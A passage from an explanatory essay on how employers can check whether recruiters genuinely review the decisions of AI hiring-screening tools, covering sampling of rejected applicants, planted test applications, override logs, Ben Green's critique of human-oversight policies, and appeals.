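On average, the sample will include three of the 47 wrongly rejected applicants. Inviting those three does not help the other 44 unless the employer investigates further. Sampling tests the tool, but the recruiter does not review every applicant, so it does not satisfy the ICO's requirement for meaningful involvement in each decision. The employer should decide in advance how many mistakes would make it lower the cut-off, read more files or stop using the tool. Otherwise it will be tempted to treat whatever it finds as acceptable.

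The recruiter should not know which files come from the rejected pool, or she will expect to reject them. Her employer could mix the 60 files sampled from that pool with the 60 from the shortlist and hide all the scores. She would then spend six hours reading 120 applications, three hours more than usual. If she wanted to invite equal numbers from both groups, the tool would be doing little to identify the applicants she prefers.

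A random sample of applicants lets the employer estimate the error rate for the whole pool. It can also include someone who scored 12 because the software failed to read most of her CV. A sample of only the applicants just below the cut-off would miss her, although mistakes are probably more common in that group.

Sampling can find faults that bias checks miss. According to Mondaq's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment*, the ICO expects employers to test for bias regularly and carry out monthly bias reviews. Those checks would not reveal that a tool was losing CVs at random.

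A recruiter's reading of a rejected file is only an opinion. To test it, the employer could interview some of the applicants she picks out, as the company in Cowgill's experiment did with applicants its algorithm had selected. This costs more, but it also gives the rejected applicants who are interviewed a chance of getting the job.

### Why agreement rates prove little

An employer can't tell whether a recruiter's review is real just from how often she agrees with the tool. Suppose two recruiters each handle 1,000 recommendations, 50 of which are wrong, and both agree with the tool 95% of the time. The first reads every application and forms her own view, while the second accepts every recommendation unless a colleague happens to mention the applicant's name.

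| | Reads independently | Defers to the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations followed | 950 | 950 |
| Wrong recommendations corrected | 40 | 2 |
| Right recommendations overturned | 10 | 48 |
| Final decisions that are right | 98% | 90% |

The first recruiter improves the tool's results, and the second makes them worse. Their employer can see only the first row of the table, because it doesn't know which 50 recommendations were wrong.

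### Planting known errors

An employer can avoid this problem by planting errors. It might write ten applications from invented people who clearly suit the job, give them low scores, and count how many of those scores the recruiter overrides. If the first recruiter corrects 80% of the tool's errors, as in the table, she should override about eight. The second overrides 5% of recommendations, more or less at random, so she would probably override one or none. Her chance of overriding three or more is about 1%.

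Ten planted errors are enough to tell these two recruiters apart, but not recruiters whose skill is more similar. A recruiter who catches 60% of errors has about a one-in-six chance of finding at least eight of the ten, so employers should be cautious about ranking recruiters on the results.

The test also needs some correct recommendations, or a recruiter could get full marks by overriding everything. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment in which people received AI advice on sales listings, separates the four possible results:

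| | Tool is right | Tool is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person follows it | Correct adherence | Detrimental adherence |
| Person overrides it | Detrimental override | Corrective override |

A recruiter who reads well should have a high rate of corrective override and a low rate of detrimental override. Cecil and colleagues' materials could serve as a model. The researchers designed the CVs to meet or fail a list of criteria, so they knew which advice was wrong.

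The invented applications test the recruiter's judgement if the employer puts them among the files she normally reads. Putting them in the rejected pool tests the whole process, including whether she ever looks there. If she finds none of them because her manager gives her three hours for 1,000 applicants, the result reflects her workload more than her ability.

Convincing fake applications take time to write, and somebody has to remove them before they take up interview slots. Recruiters may resent being tricked, so it is fairer to tell them that tests will happen, without saying when. The results may overstate how well recruiters catch errors, since a nurse with every required qualification and a score of 12 is easier to spot than someone the tool has slightly underrated. The experiments use known errors to measure how much people rely on AI, so they don't show that regular tests would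 keep recruiters alert.

### Logging overrides and reading time

Software can record which files a recruiter opened, how long she kept them open, what she decided before and after seeing the score, and why she overrode it. Recording this takes little effort once the system is in place, but someone has to examine the records.

Logs are better evidence that a review did not happen than that it did. If the recruiter never opened 940 files, she did not consider those applications individually. If she had a file open for three minutes, she may have read it carefully or been doing something else.

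Recruiters may also change their behaviour if they know their manager is measuring it. A target for overrides would encourage them to reject good recommendations, and a target for reading time would encourage them to leave files open. *Barriers to AI Adoption* had an HR specialist evaluate workers in its experiment because employees care how others see them, and those impressions can affect whether they are promoted or dismissed. A recruiter might likewise agree or disagree with a tool to make a good impression.

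The employer will learn more by looking for patterns in the logs. It could check whether recruiters reinstate men more often than women with similar scores, or whether the people they reinstate do well at interview. Recruiters' reasons for overriding the tool may also reveal a fault in it. If six recruiters write in the same month that it missed experience gained abroad, the employer should correct the software instead of relying on recruiters to notice every case.

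### Protecting recruiters who disagree

A recruiter may spot a mistake and still approve it because disagreeing is more trouble. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly. They also say that effort and cost help determine whether a person can realistically intervene.

An employer can make it easier for recruiters to disagree with the tool by counting the time they spend reading applications as part of the job, requiring hiring managers to consider the people recruiters add, and no longer treating every override as a delay. If it wants written reasons, it can ask for them in a random selection of cases, including some where the recruiter agreed with the tool, because requiring reasons only for overrides makes it easier to agree.

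An employer should not shield a recruiter from blame for every override, since many overrides are mistakes, but it should judge her on a series of cases. If it blames her for reinstating one applicant who then interviews badly, she is unlikely to reinstate another, and nobody will blame her for the good applicants she leaves in the rejected pool.

Recruiters also need someone to report faults to. The hiring appendix by Gaube and colleagues divides oversight among three roles. The hiring manager checks whether the tool is suitable for each applicant. A technician monitors its overall performance and looks for shifts in different groups' scores, while a compliance officer judges whether reported problems are unfair to applicants. The manager can ignore a score, but the technician and the compliance officer can stop the tool.

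Dividing the work also creates a risk that each person leaves it to someone else. When Gaube and colleagues applied their template to hiring, they found that having two designated overseers created this risk, and they concluded that the roles needed clearer definitions.

The appendix also lists the risk that the manager may miss problems because there are many applicants and little time. It doesn't specify how many applicants one manager can handle, though this largely determines whether she can check each one as required. An employer that fills in the template should therefore add the number of files and the hours available. Gaube and colleagues tested whether the template was practical in four fields. They didn't test whether it led to fewer wrong decisions, and they describe evaluating oversight as an unsolved problem.

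### Green's case for evidence first

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, doubts that better reviews will be enough. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that call for people to oversee algorithms. He argues that most research shows people can't do what these policies expect, and that by appearing to provide a safeguard, the policies make it easier to adopt a flawed tool and to blame the person operating it.

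One of his examples is Austria's public employment service, which used an algorithm to help decide what support jobseekers should get. The service praised the algorithm's objectivity and precision, but when critics raised concerns, it called the algorithm a mere "second opinion" that staff had to review. A vendor can do much the same by advertising accurate matching to employers and then describing its product as decision support when an applicant complains.

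Green also criticises the idea that frequent overrides make a tool safe. If policymakers don't trust an algorithm without many overrides, he says, they should improve it or stop using it. He finds a similar problem in a Wisconsin court ruling that allowed judges to consider a risk score when sentencing, as long as it did not determine the sentence. A score is useless unless it changes some decisions, so it has to be good enough to justify changing them. An employer that says its fit scores don't affect who gets hired should explain why it pays for them.

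Green would require a government agency to justify using an algorithm before adopting it. The agency would have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and that people can oversee it as proposed. Developers would test it first with laypeople and then with the professionals who will use it. The public or a democratically accountable body would have to approve the agency's report, and the agency would keep monitoring overrides afterwards.

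An employer could run a small version of this test. Suppose 20 recruiters each read 40 old or invented applications, half of them with the tool and half without it. At three minutes per application, this would take 40 hours in total, less than reading the rejected pool for one job. The employer could then compare each recruiter's accuracy with the other recruiters' and with the tool's.

Gaube and colleagues describe the most demanding goal of oversight as synergy, where a person and a tool together do better than either alone. People working with the tool in the experiments by Cecil and colleagues would not have met this goal. Anyone who accepted all the tool's advice would have been right about 75% of the time, and no group that received advice averaged that high.

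One reply employers and vendors can make to Green is that he wrote about governments, which have powers over citizens that employers lack. He says much of his analysis applies outside government too, but a private company has no electorate to approve its tools. Workers' representatives or an independent auditor could examine the evidence instead, though neither would represent applicants.

It is also unfair to demand proof only from the new method. A recruiter who reads the first 200 CVs and ignores the rest has no evidence that her method works either, and refusing to adopt a better tool would leave good applicants worse off. Green replies that rejecting an algorithm doesn't have to mean keeping the old process. That is true, but an employer still has to choose some process, so the test should compare the tool with what the employer would actually use instead.

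Green also accepts that oversight might improve. He calls its upper limit "an open empirical question" and sees promise in having people decide before they see the algorithm's suggestion. Gaube and colleagues share his worry about an illusion of control and respond by broadening oversight to include the technician and the compliance officer. Green reserves the term "oversight" for judgements about individual cases, so part of the disagreement is about what the word means.

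One of his objections would apply even if oversight were perfect. If a tool is unjust in itself, careful review only makes it harder to oppose. An employer can plant errors to test whether recruiters notice a mistaken personality score, but that test can't settle whether the employer should score applicants' personalities at all.

### Admitting that screening is automated

An employer could instead admit that software makes the first cut and focus on correcting its mistakes. The ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) tells applicants that an employer may reject a low-scoring application before a recruiter can review it. UK law generally allows this with safeguards, while EU law is stricter.

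Some applicants may accept such an arrangement. In public research for the ICO, people were generally comfortable with automated CV filtering but warier of profiling, such as online behavioural assessments. Green's proposal also supports it. He thinks governments can rely mainly on an algorithm when it is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion, and he warns that too much human involvement in such cases could make decisions worse. Checking a nurse's registration meets these conditions much better than predicting whether she will suit a team.

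The weakness of appeals is that few applicants might use them. The table compares appeals with reading the rejected pool, again on the assumption that the tool wrongly rejected 47 of the 940. An appeal takes 15 minutes to review, and an ordinary reading takes three.

| Method | Hours of work | Wrongly rejected applicants whose files a person reads |
|---|---|---|
| Read every rejected application | 47 | 47 |
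| Read a random sample of 60 | 3 | About 3 |
| Appeals from 5% of all rejected applicants | 12 | About 2 |
| Appeals from 20% of those wrongly rejected and 5% of the rest | 14 | About 9 |

The appeal rates are assumptions, but they show that the value of appeals depends on who makes them. If good applicants are no more likely to appeal than anyone else, appeals reach fewer of them than a random sample does and take four times as long. Appeals do better if wrongly rejected applicants are more likely to use them, but even in the last row, 38 of the 47 never appeal.

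An employer can make good appeals more likely by putting an appeal link in the rejection email and showing each applicant what the software extracted from her CV. An applicant who sees that it recorded only two of her four jobs knows what to challenge. Showing her this before the decision would be better still, because she could correct the record in a couple of minutes and might never need to appeal.

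The person who reviews an appeal can also defer to the tool, particularly if she can see a low score and an earlier rejection. Her employer can hide both until she has made a provisional decision, and mix a few invented appeals with known answers into the real ones.
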